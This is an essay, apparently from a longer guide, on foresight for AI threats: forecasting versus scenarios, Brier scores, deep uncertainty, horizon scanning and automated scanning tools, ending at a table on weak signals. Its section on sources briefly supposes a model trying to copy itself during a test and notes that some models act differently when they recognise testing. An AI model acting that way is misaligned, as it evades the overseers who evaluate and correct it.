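# Scenario-based foresight for AI threats: horizon scanning, weak signals and wild cards

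## How foresight differs from prediction

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures in order to prepare for them. Armies, companies and governments have practised it since the 1950s, at first for nuclear war and the oil trade and more recently for artificial intelligence (AI). In horizon scanning, practitioners search many sources for early evidence of change. They find many weak signals, which are early, incomplete and ambiguous evidence that something important may be changing. They also consider wild cards, which are events that look unlikely but would have large effects. They use this material to write scenarios, usually several in a set. Each scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold.

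The AI threats considered here include deliberate misuse, malfunction, the loss of human control over AI systems, and wider harm to societies and to relations between states. Some of these have already happened on a small scale, and others have never happened. Specialists disagree about nearly all of them, including how soon they might come, which is the main reason to study several possible futures instead of planning for only one.

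### One attack, two questions

One possible AI threat is a large cyberattack run by AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science's set of scenarios for British policymakers, lists AI-enabled cyberattacks among the dangers that could do significant harm even if AI doesn't improve dramatically.

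A forecast is a checkable statement of what will happen or how likely it is. A forecaster therefore has to turn the attack into a question with a definite answer, such as whether a cyberattack in which AI agents carried out most of the steps will cause more than $100 billion of damage before the end of 2030. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, uses damage above $100 billion as one mark of large-scale misuse in its AI scenarios. The forecaster gives a probability, say 10 percent, and in January 2031 someone can score it against what happened.

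The usual score, devised by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Our forecaster scores 0.01 if no such attack comes (0.1 squared) and 0.81 if one does (0.9 squared). One question is weak evidence of skill, since events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten. Over a few hundred questions, the average starts to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Forecasters cannot expect to improve their scores by stating a probability they do not believe.

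Unlike a forecaster, a scenario writer starts by assuming that something has happened. A scenario might be set in the spring of 2029, when agents running on a freely downloadable AI model have been inside the payment networks and hospital systems of four countries for a month. The writer asks what fails first, who has the authority to disconnect a hospital, and what the government would wish it had paid for in 2027. The writer then produces a story about that spring, along with others in which the attack takes a different course or the defenders win. The set is useful if people who have worked through it prepare better than they would have without it.

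A scenario can be useful without coming true. If a health ministry discovers through a scenario that its backups depend on the same password system as its live records, and fixes this, the exercise has succeeded even if the events imagined for 2029 never happen. A scenario that comes true in every detail was useless if nobody changed a plan because of it. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* makes the same distinction between forecasting, which people improve by finding and training accurate forecasters, and foresight, which is meant to improve planning in the present.

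Scenarios are much harder to test than forecasts. Nobody can rerun 2029 with an unprepared ministry and compare the results. Scenario writers are therefore protected from failure in a way that forecasters are not, which matters when someone defends a set of scenarios by saying that nobody meant it as a prediction.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Forecasting alone is often the right approach. An insurer that covers small firms against fake invoices has thousands of past claims to work from, so it knows roughly what can happen and how often, and it can set a premium. Since Frank Knight in the 1920s, economists have called this risk, and they keep the word uncertainty for cases where nobody has a sound basis for the odds.

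The attack of 2029 is one of the harder cases because it involves deep uncertainty. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) uses that term when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its various inputs are, or which values should be used to rank the results. Any one of these is enough, and all three apply to the attack. People disagree about whether better AI helps attackers more than defenders, how capable the freely downloadable models of 2029 will be, and how much open research to give up for extra safety. They may also disagree about which outcomes are possible, since an attack could take a form that nobody has thought of.

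The Government Office for Science holds that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be reduced by gathering more data. That seems too strong for AI attacks, because we learn something about what agents can do from each year's incident reports, even if no number of reports will settle what open research is worth. The definition from Lempert and colleagues, which is based on what people know and can agree on, fits better.

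Foresight practitioners also sort futures into four kinds: possible, plausible, probable and preferable. A possible future is one that no known law of nature rules out, which probably includes an attack that disables every networked computer on earth in one night. A plausible future also has a believable chain of causes leading to it from the present, as the month-long intrusion into four countries does. A probable future is one that is likely to happen, such as a growing number of smaller and cheaper attacks. Preferable futures depend on values and may belong to any of the other three kinds. Most people would include a world in which defenders use AI to find and repair the flaws before attackers do.

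Plausibility and probability are easy to confuse. Adding detail to a story tends to make it more convincing, but every added detail makes it less probable. If a story depends on five developments, each with a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. A good scenario often depends on far more than five, so the probability of any full scenario, taken literally, is close to zero. A sensible question about likelihood is therefore about the broad class of futures that the scenario represents.

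### From nuclear war to government offices

RAND, an American research organisation that grew out of work for the US Air Force, dates its first efforts on scenario analysis and the Delphi method to the late 1950s and 1960s. In the Delphi method, experts answer questions separately over several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers between rounds. Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known scenario writer, described imagined nuclear crises and wars move by move, including what would come after the first exchange, because he thought officials were avoiding decisions they might have to make. He took the word "scenario" from the film business.

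Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Shell. Around 1972, his team showed managers a future in which the exporting countries held back supply and the price of oil jumped, while the industry was planning for steady growth. The oil shock came in October 1973. Wack cared more about whether managers had changed their picture of the oil market than about having anticipated the shock, and he found changing that picture harder than writing the scenarios. Shell became the field's standard success story, though much of what people know about it comes from Wack and his colleagues.

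Governments then took up foresight too. Singapore's defence ministry adopted scenario planning in the late 1980s, Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, and Britain started its Foresight programme in 1994. The programme's successor, a team in the Government Office for Science, produces the British AI scenarios. Meanwhile, RAND researchers had begun using computers to generate thousands of possible futures. Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006) describes a RAND book in which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes reject the question "What will the future bring?" as unanswerable and instead ask about the long-term effects of today's actions.

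### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, described policymaking as making complicated bets and asked for "estimates of the relevant betting odds", according to Lawfare. Scenario writers have mostly declined to give such estimates. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write that scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to judge anything finer than plausibility, while forecasters think they can work out the odds.

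Climate scientists have had this argument longest and in most detail. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the twenty-first century. The scenario team held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in the journal *Nature*, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that the world must first assess how likely the warming is. Two months later Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the scenarios, and Grubler replied in the same journal. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001), they wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely.

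Schneider's side worried that if experts gave no probabilities, decision-makers would invent their own without the techniques experts use to control bias, a concern summed up in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). Climate modellers who wanted a probability range for future warming did invent their own, by treating 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Equal weights only reflect how many scenarios of each kind a team chose to write. CFG, for example, left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) lead to no large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more for policy, though it stated that the harmless case is not unlikely. A reader who counted its scenarios would wrongly conclude that such models always lead to large-scale misuse.

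Priorities suffer too. Without probabilities, as Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025), in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, put it, policymakers cannot tell a "tail event" from a "clear and present danger", and investors cannot price anything. They concede that bankers use ordinary financial scenarios without probabilities all the time. But bankers have decades or centuries of market history from which to judge how severe a scenario is, and nobody has that for climate change. (Nobody has it for AI agents either.)

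Rebonato and colleagues then estimate the probabilities in two ways. One method starts from the emission cuts economists recommend and corrects for how far governments have fallen short of such advice. The other uses maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out distribution consistent with a few accepted facts, here mainly today's carbon price and a ceiling on what societies would ever spend. The two methods give similar results, with a probability of at most a few percent for keeping warming to 1.5°C by 2100 and around 35 to 40 percent for exceeding 3°C. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both methods rely on the same carbon prices and spending limits. A similar estimate for AI attacks would need comparable data, and it is not obvious what could serve, though cyber-insurance premiums might.

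There are reasons to avoid numerical probabilities besides reluctance to be wrong. Lempert and colleagues point out that experts' probability estimates may be inaccurate, and that a government acting on them may concentrate its resources too narrowly and become less resilient. Officials also tend to believe the estimates that suit their existing views. Once a probability is written down, people treat it as a fact, when it may only summarize somebody's assumptions. A ministry told that a major cyberattack has a 2 percent probability may stop thinking about it.

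The two sides disagree about when probabilities should enter the analysis. The common procedure, which Lempert and colleagues call predict-then-act, begins with agreed probabilities and then ranks policies by their expected results. Their alternative begins with a policy and looks for futures in which it fails. Analysts using either approach might run the same computer model thousands of times with different inputs. An analyst who predicts first would report how probable each result is. One who starts from the policy would sort the runs by whether the policy did well or badly, find out what the bad runs have in common, and look for an inexpensive way to hedge against them. This analyst would consider probability only after that, by asking how likely the bad cases would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

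The cyberattack shows how this works (the figures are invented). Say that separate backup systems for hospitals and payment networks cost 200 million dollars a year, that the attack would do 100 billion dollars of damage, and that the backups would prevent a tenth of it. If *C* is the yearly cost, *L* the loss and *e* the share of the loss that the backups prevent, they pay for themselves once the yearly chance of the attack exceeds

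*p* = *C* / (*e* × *L*) = 0.2 billion / (0.1 × 100 billion) = 2 percent.

People now need to agree only that the chance is above 2 percent, not whether it is 4 percent or 30. But if the experts' estimates range from 0.5 to 20 percent, the calculation can't settle the decision, and people are back to arguing about the probability. The damage figure and the prevented share are also guesses. Lempert and colleagues accept that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one, and that predict-then-act is probably more useful where scientists can put firm bounds on a problem or where there are few ways to hedge.

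A quarter of a century after the exchange in *Nature*, the climate scenario writers still give no numerical probabilities, but they do judge likelihood in words. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) designed the newest set, described in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They require only that each scenario be plausible, which they define as having a "non-negligible likelihood", and they expect people to judge the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. They also call the old high-emissions scenario implausible now, given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policy and recent emission trends.

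The refusal also didn't stop people from reading the scenarios as forecasts. In May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", a claim that Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* rebutted. He was referring to a closely related version of the same high-emissions scenario, which its authors had never predicted would happen.

Like the climate scientists, the Government Office for Science and CFG did not assign probabilities to their AI scenarios. The Government Office for Science treated likelihood as outside its scope. CFG considered estimating it but decided against doing so, because it wanted policymakers to focus on each future and the decisions that lead there rather than on which path was more probable. The British scenarios would also be hard to assign probabilities to. According to their methodology, the five scenarios overlap,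 so the real future may mix several or move from one to another, and they leave out anything the UK government might do. Probabilities that add up to 100 percent require outcomes that exclude one another, and the real future will include British policy. One could estimate the probability that AI progress slows before 2030, but the probability of "Slow Burn", the scenario in which progress slows and AI does little damage, is not well defined.

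Even so, the office also makes forecasts. Its key findings include that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that AI systems will likely operate more autonomously by 2030. Nobody can score these forecasts, because the office gives no probability for "likely" and no measure of autonomy. The critics are right on this point. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* complains that people who write about AI and security often switch from probabilistic thinking to scenarios. In Mechanical Dolphin's interview *The Only Winning Move* (2020), the foresight scholar Peter Scoblic makes the related complaint that planners who treat the future as entirely unknowable are as dogmatic as the modellers of the 1950s who thought they could calculate it.

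### Forecasts as parts of scenarios

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) called for using foresight and prediction together. RAND has since applied the idea to AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which reviews predictions of when AI will do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It recommends treating such forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it.

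Foresight practitioners have good reason to distrust point estimates. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. A plan based on the earlier survey would have needed major revision within a year. Changing the wording of the question can also move the date by 10 to 15 years, and AI forecasts in general have little track record.

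Sarma and colleagues take defence planning as their model. Officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether it is plausible, whether it would matter, and whether they are unprepared for it. Forecasts and the trends behind them, such as growth in computing power, help planners decide which scenarios to include and how early to date them. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. An official can learn little from a 20 percent estimate about whether any particular action would change the chance of the event. For a cyberattack, it would be more useful to estimate the chance both with and without a government requirement for separate backups and tighter access controls.

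I think the defence analogy carries less than it seems to.

Planners prepare for a Taiwan crisis without calculating its odds, and they don't prepare for an invasion by Iceland, because they already have a rough idea of how likely each is. Calling a scenario "plausible" expresses this judgement without a number. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge the danger that people can defend almost any amount of spending on precautions by pointing to a catastrophe that might conceivably happen. Some judgement of likelihood has to limit the list of scenarios, and it is better to state it, if only as a rough range.

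Probabilities make most sense for individual events within a scenario. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman), a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, breaks each scenario down into its driving forces and the signals that would show them at work. It turns the signals into questions that forecasters can answer and later score, and prioritizes the questions whose answers would be most informative for planners. For the attack of 2029, one question might be whether AI agents will shut down a hospital for more than a week before the end of 2027. Planners then add the probabilities to the scenarios and re-examine their assumptions if an answer surprises them. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) likewise recommends that intelligence analysts use forecasting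 alongside scenario planning, not in place of it. This arrangement addresses much of Schneider's worry, because planners get probabilities from people with a scored record. It also means that nobody has to estimate the probability of a whole scenario.

Foresight begins with scanning for early evidence. Analysts judge the weak signals, add wild cards, and identify the critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome but whose direction is unknown. They combine these into a small set of scenarios. Officials then stress-test a plan by checking how it would perform in each scenario, and fix it where it fails. They also choose signposts, which are observable developments that suggest which scenario events are moving towards. A signpost becomes a trigger if officials set a threshold for it in advance. Once events cross that threshold, officials review the plan or act.

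## Horizon scanning: finding and sorting early evidence

A horizon-scanning team reads news, research papers, patents and official reports, talks to people with unpublished knowledge, and draws up a short list of developments that deserve attention. Deciding what to do about them comes later. For this reason, Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, distinguishes scanning from foresight. Foresight always includes a scanning phase, but scanning involves no debate or strategy, and an organisation can run it on its own or even automate it.

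Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) distinguish exploratory scanning from issue-centred scanning in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*. An exploratory team searches widely for the first signs of anything new, without a particular issue in mind. Issue-centred scanning starts with a known issue and looks for further signs that it is, or isn't, emerging. They adapt their outline of the process from Amanatidou and colleagues (2012).

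A health ministry worried about the attack of 2029 would do issue-centred scanning. It would collect every report of an intrusion in which AI agents did some of the work, and check whether their share of the work was growing. An exploratory scan might find something the ministry had no reason to search for, such as insurers starting to exclude damage done by AI agents from hospital policies. Issue-centred scanning takes less work, because the team knows which words to search for, but it is useless against a threat that nobody has identified yet. Most organisations need both, since anything an exploratory scan finds needs watching afterwards.

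### A scan from start to finish

William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, has led a scan of threats and opportunities for wildlife every year since 2009, and his teams publish their workings in unusual detail. According to *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019), the idea came from a biofuels programme that President Bush announced in his 2006 State of the Union address. The European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland thought they could have foreseen the issue if anyone had been looking. The scan has an annual budget of £9,000.

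Organisers begin a scan by defining its question. They decide how far ahead to look, how much of the world to cover, who should take part and who will use the results. A short trial can help them set the scope. Wintle and colleagues describe a US Forest Service team that started with "natural resources and the environment", found it far too broad, and chose forests instead. The conservation scan asks which little-known developments could affect biodiversity worldwide in the next five to ten years. For a scan of AI, "AI threats" would also be too broad, and ten years is a very long time. The health ministry might therefore ask which little-known developments could let AI agents disrupt hospitals within two years.

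Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues assembled 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers for the seventeenth scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. The participants drew on their own research and consulted about 700 people by email, on social media and in conversation. More than a tenth of those consulted were from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. Each participant then submitted two to five issues, for a total of 96. In a similar exercise, *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, the experts also searched news outlets, blogs, podcasts, government reports and recent scientific papers.

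Next the organisers removed six issues about current shifts in funding, which were outside the scope, and merged two pairs of near-duplicates, leaving 88. Duplicates can split the vote. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* points out that breadth also affects the vote. An issue as wide as "regulation of bioengineering" contains dozens of narrower ones, so it tends to beat any of them. Sutherland and Ockendon have found that specific issues work best, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic.

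All 26 participants then privately scored the 88 issues from 1 to 1000 for novelty and potential impact. They worked from lists in three different orders, because people tire and score the last items carelessly. The organisers converted each person's scores to ranks, which removes the difference between generous and harsh scorers. They then combined the ranks by taking the median, or middle value. Earlier scans used the mean, which lets one hostile scorer drag down an issue that everyone else takes seriously. For example, if five people rank an issue 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 80th, its mean rank is 19.6 but its median rank is 5.

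The organisers then merged another pair of issues on the shortlist and replaced two others, one because it raised ethical concerns and one because an earlier scan had covered it. They also marked three as too well known, because more than 55 percent of the participants had heard of them. Anyone could argue for keeping a well-known issue or for restoring one that had ranked too low. The panel kept one issue this way, leaving 35 on the shortlist.

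Each participant investigated four or five of these issues, none of them their own. Wintle and colleagues explain that organisers usually assign an issue to people who are not experts in it, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions, and that the experts will speak up anyway. The panel met in September 2025, with 23 members in person and three online. They discussed the issues one at a time and scored each privately as soon as its discussion ended. The 15 issues with the best median ranks made the final list. They included the kilometres of plastic cable that fibre-optic drones leave behind in war zones, and weight-loss drugs that may reduce demand for beef and therefore for pasture. The panel gave extra scrutiny to two submitted issues that participants had prepared with generative AI, and neither made the final list.

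The procedure is a version of the Delphi method with a meeting added. It is cheap, orderly and easy to copy, but anyone scanning for AI threats should change some of its features. Using the median limits the influence of one eccentric scorer, but it can also hide early evidence, which often reaches one person first. If one participant has seen something alarming at first hand and ranks it top, while the other 25 have never heard of it and rank it around 60th, its median rank is about 60 and it is dropped unless that participant argues for it. An AI scan should probably let each participant keep one issue on the list regardless of the vote.

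The single score is another problem. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues (2014) told scorers to give a 1 both to a well-known issue and to an obscure one that was unlikely to have substantial effects, so nobody can tell from a 1 whether the panel thought the issue was familiar, harmless or improbable. Scoring novelty, impact and likelihood separately would take longer, but it would let a team pick out improbable issues with very large effects, which an average can hide.

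The novelty rule also keeps many of the worst dangers off the final list. The 2026 panel excluded the worldwide cuts to conservation funding because everyone already knew about them. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) likens the scan to a risk register, which is a little misleading, since a risk register would list the funding cuts near the top. In a scan of AI threats, the same rule would exclude fraud with cloned voices and AI-written phishing emails.

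### What became of the first fifteen topics

Few scanning teams go back to check whether the topics they identified became important. *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) traced the 15 topics of the 2009 scan through a decade of scientific literature and news. Five, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and environmental uses of mobile sensors, had become prominent and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

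It is tempting to call this an accuracy of 11 out of 15, or 73 percent. If only the five big successes count, it is 33 percent. Either number is what information scientists call precision, the share of the items on a list that deserved to be there. The number that matters more for a warning system is recall, the share of all the important developments that made it onto the list:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

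recall = hits / (hits + misses)

The review gives no figure for recall, because calculating it would require a list of every issue that became important to conservation after 2009, including those the panel never thought of. The 2014 team had already recognized this problem and suggested judging scans by whether the proportion of missed issues, such as biofuels, falls over time.

Even the precision is hard to interpret without a baseline. One well-read ecologist might have produced an equally good list in an afternoon. A better comparison would be the issues that reached the workshop but lost the final vote. If those issues later spread as widely as the ones the panel chose, the vote did not improve the selection.

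The individual verdicts are also open to doubt. Counts of papers and news stories measure attention, which is only loosely related to harm. Eight of the nine people who wrote the review were also on the 2014 panel, so they were largely assessing their own work. Broad topics are also easy to score as successes. The 2016 scan listed artificial superintelligence, which the 2026 team reports "has undergone a rapid development". AI has advanced fast since 2016, but the team's evidence is mostly about software that identifies species and processes sound recordings, not about superintelligence.

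A warning that helps prevent a threat can look like a false alarm. In 2016 the panel listed unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, which melting ice was opening up. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans it for at least 16 years, so a simple tally would count the threat as one that never materialised. Sutherland and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether listing an issue changed what happened to it. The 2014 team did trace one case, in which American food-safety regulators learned, partly through the 2012 scan, that clearing wildlife and wild plants from around crops could damage ecosystems.

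Mongabay concludes that scanning should improve preparedness rather than accuracy. The review also has some evidence on this from 12 conservation organisations. Between 2009 and the review, the proportion of them working on a topic rose for nine of the topics and fell for six. This is a modest result, and nobody knows how much of the rise the scan caused. More encouragingly, the topics participants chose over ten years of scans had little relation to their own expertise, so the panels do not seem to have been promoting their own fields.

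### How the OECD scans for risks and technologies

Sutherland's panels produce only a list, but governments usually want to know how a danger would unfold. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a method for this, described in *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*. It starts with a scan for weak signals that draws on unusual sources, including patent analysis, forecasts by crowds of volunteers and generative AI. Analysts then work out what each risk could lead to.

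One technique is the futures wheel, in which analysts write an event in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in an outer ring. If AI agents shut down a hospital's records, the inner ring might include cancelled operations and a return to paper. The outer ring might include overcrowding at the next hospital and a shortage of staff who remember how to work on paper. In cross-impact analysis, analysts take risks in pairs and estimate how much one would change the chance of the other. They might put the yearly chance of a major attack on hospitals at 3 percent in general and at 10 percent in the year after thieves copy a leading developer's model (both figures are invented). A table of such pairs shows which risks make many others more likely, and those may deserve attention even if they do little damage themselves.

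Finally, the analysts place the risks in several imagined settings, which the OECD calls "Risk-Worlds", to see how the risks change with their surroundings. Throughout, they focus on risks "at source", meaning the vulnerabilities and connections that let them grow. This suits AI threats fairly well, because a ministry can find out this year which hospitals share a password system, even though it can't do much about what AI models will be capable of in 2029.

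Technology scanning is a busier field. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by organisations ranging from small government units to international bodies. It identifies advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering as key technologies, and reports that early signals are hard to interpret and that scanning needs stronger standards. *Scan of scans*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, synthesises 64 openly available scans. The institute's *Models of Horizon Scanning*, a 2015 study for the European Commission, found no single model that fits every organisation.

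Pooling scans is a good way to learn how other teams scan, but a weaker way to find new threats. The more scans a synthesis covers, the more it favours what scanners already agree on. Scanning teams read one another's reports, so a technology that appears in 50 scans may have got there through a handful of original observations. Most science ministries also already know about technologies that appear this often, such as quantum computers.

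### Where to look for AI threats

For AI, unlike wildlife, private companies hold much of the best evidence. A team scanning for AI threats would use at least five kinds of public source. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, catalogue reported harms, mostly from news coverage. Government institutes and independent testers publish evaluations of what particular models can do. When developers release a new model, they publish a system card that describes how they tested the model and what went wrong. Researchers post preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Security agencies report on what criminals and hostile states are doing.

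| Source | What a scanning team can learn | What the team will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Dated cases of real harm, in sufficient numbers to sort by type | Incidents that victims or developers keep quiet; harms too slow or spread out to make a news story |
| Model evaluations | Dangerous abilities, sometimes before anyone has misused them | Abilities that nobody tested; what a model could do with better tools or more attempts; most unreleased models |
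| System cards | Test results and odd behaviour that only the developer could observe | Whatever the developer leaves out; models that it uses internally and has not released |
| Preprints | New methods of attack and defence, often before anyone uses them | Secret research; whether a method works outside the laboratory |
| Security agencies' reports | What attackers actually do, including evidence from intelligence | Classified detail; cases still under investigation |

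These sources share their largest gaps. A developer may use a model internally for weeks or months before publishing anything about it, and a company may never disclose an embarrassing incident. Reading more public documents won't fill these gaps. Wintle and colleagues describe similar limits for online scanning in general, since events reach the web late and owners withhold commercially or politically sensitive material. They note that people can reach unpublished work that search software can't. For AI threats, this means talking to developers' staff, the specialists companies call in after a break-in, and insurers who see the claims. Such people may be hard to find. Sutherland and Ockendon say they have particularly struggled to recruit participants with a good grasp of new technologies.

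The public sources also overlap, which can mislead. Suppose a developer mentions in a system card that its model tried to copy itself during a test. Within a month, the same test may also appear in a news story, an incident database, a preprint and an agency's report. A team that treats these five items as separate signals would count one test five times. To remove duplicates, the team has to trace each item back to the original observation, which takes much longer than comparing headlines.

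Numbers from incident databases need similar care. If the number of entries doubles in a year, there may be twice as many incidents, or twice as many people using AI, or more journalists covering the subject. Evaluations, by contrast, can understate risk. When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, that is weak evidence of safety, because the model may succeed once somebody gives it better tools, and some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

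### Letting software do the reading

Much of the work in a scan is reading, and software can now do a good part of it. Programs send out search queries, copy the text of web pages, delete duplicates, sort items by topic and rank them by likely relevance. In public health, services such as HealthMap have for years searched automatically for signs of an outbreak, while people do the analysis. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) identifies possible uses for AI at every stage of a scan, but the fewest at the beginning, when an organisation decides what it cares about.

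The best measurements come from a British centre that scans for new medical technology. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* describes two tools that Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built for the centre. One sends a list of queries to Google News, collects up to 100 articles for each, and merges the duplicates. It ranks the articles by how high Google placed them, and then by how many queries returned them.

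The other tool helps an analyst sort what the searches have found. The analyst marks a few relevant items, and a language model turns every text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then compares each unread text *b* with the relevant texts *a*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is close to 1 when two texts cover much the same subject. The program moves the most similar texts to the top, the analyst reads and marks some of them, and the program ranks the rest again. A fuller version adds a conventional classifier, which also learns from the irrelevant items, and an OpenAI language model, which labels each text yes or no.

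Schmidt and colleagues replayed this process on 12 sets of documents from finished horizon scans and four from reviews in toxicology, where people had already marked every item. They measured how much reading the tool would have saved by the time the analyst had found 95 percent of the relevant items, that is, at a recall of 95 percent. Somebody reading in random order would on average have 5 percent of the pile left at that point, so the saving is

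*W* = *U* − 0.05,

where *U* is the share still unread. If the analyst reaches 95 percent recall after 450 documents out of 1,000, *U* is 0.55 and the saving is 50 percent.

The headline saving is around 65 percent, but the fuller version saved an average of 50 percent across all 16 sets, and the toxicology reviews raise that average. For the 12 sets from real horizon scans, the average was about 39 percent. These savings were calculated in hindsight. During a live scan, the analyst doesn't know how many relevant items remain and so can't tell when recall has reached 95 percent. When Schmidt and colleagues added a statistical rule for stopping safely, the average saving fell to 20 percent.

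That is still a day a week for a full-time reader. But the tools had the most trouble finding articles about remote possibilities, which is where an exploratory scan most needs help. They did worst on news about quantum technology in health care, where the simpler version saved almost nothing compared with reading in random order. Adding the language model's judgments raised the saving to 29 percent, and it rose to 50 percent when the researchers removed the vague and distant items from the set of relevant articles. The tests used small language models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, and current models would probably do better.

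Recall of 95 percent is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it means 95 percent of the documents that the searches returned and one analyst marked as relevant. Articles that no query found, or that the analyst wrongly rejected, do not count as misses.

Automated tools favour subjects that people already discuss, although Wintle and colleagues expect them to increasingly free scans from human searchers' biases. The news tool ranks an article higher if Google places it high and if many queries return it, and both are more likely for a popular subject. The sorting tool ranks a text higher if it resembles what the analyst has already found. Chatbots have a similar weakness. When Miles and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 for types of weak signal that warn of disease outbreaks, it listed fever cases in emergency departments, social media trends, mosquitoes and dying birds,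 all of which any epidemiologist would know. When they then asked about signals that a disease would spread beyond the first outbreak, it gave almost the same answer. Human experts still have an advantage with issues so new that, as *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* notes, they have no settled keywords.

Teams can partly correct for this by reading a random sample of the documents the software ranked last. If 200 documents from a discarded pile of 5,000 include two relevant ones, the whole pile probably contains about 50. The estimate is rough, but the team learns whether the software is missing many relevant documents. The two it finds may also be more surprising than anything at the top of the list.

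Practitioners' own reports fit these measurements quite well. The OECD and World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) describes a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. About two-thirds used AI in their work. Of those, 69 percent used it to analyse or group trends, 63 percent to develop scenarios and 60 percent for horizon scanning. Most used it for simple tasks such as summarising and first searches, where it sped up the work by about 10 to 15 percent. Saving time was the benefit they mentioned most. The most frequent complaint, at 30 percent, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal, and some worried about AI's reliance on English-language, Western and historical material.

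The survey shows what practitioners believed, and the organisers recruited them from their own networks and that of the Dubai Future Foundation, which may favour enthusiasts. Among users, 43 percent called AI essential or highly useful for foresight, compared with 16 percent of non-users. Use and opinion seem to be linked, either because using AI improves people's opinion of it or because people who already rate it highly are more likely to use it. The models have improved a great deal since the survey, so the complaints about quality may be more outdated than the other findings.

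Ranking by popularity and similarity is one cause of the lack of originality, and designers can change how systems rank. The OECD and World Economic Forum give a more general cause, that AI systems build only on existing knowledge. That can't be the whole reason, because human experts also build only on existing knowledge.

Only 53 percent of public-sector respondents thought they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 93 percent in the private sector. Confidentiality rules also keep many officials from putting sensitive documents into AI tools, and for AI threats, those documents may be the only written record of undisclosed incidents.

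## Weak signals: judging faint and ambiguous evidence

A scan gives the health ministry a list of items, most of which will never develop into threats. Officials must decide how much to do about each one while the evidence is still poor.

The management scholar Igor Ansoff made weak signals a subject of study. His paper *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975) begins with the oil crisis. Most of the firms it caught out had modern forecasting and planning systems, and commentators had blamed earlier corporate failures on the lack of such systems. Ansoff thought firms faced a dilemma about when to act. If they wait for information good enough to plan with, they will be surprised more and more often, but if they act on vague information, they have nothing specific to plan for.

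His solution was to do a little early and more as knowledge improves. He distinguished five stages of knowledge about a threat, given below in his 1980s version as reproduced in Hiltunen's *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* (2010). The examples are invented.

| Stage of knowledge | What the ministry knows about AI-run attacks | What it could justify doing |
|---|---|---|
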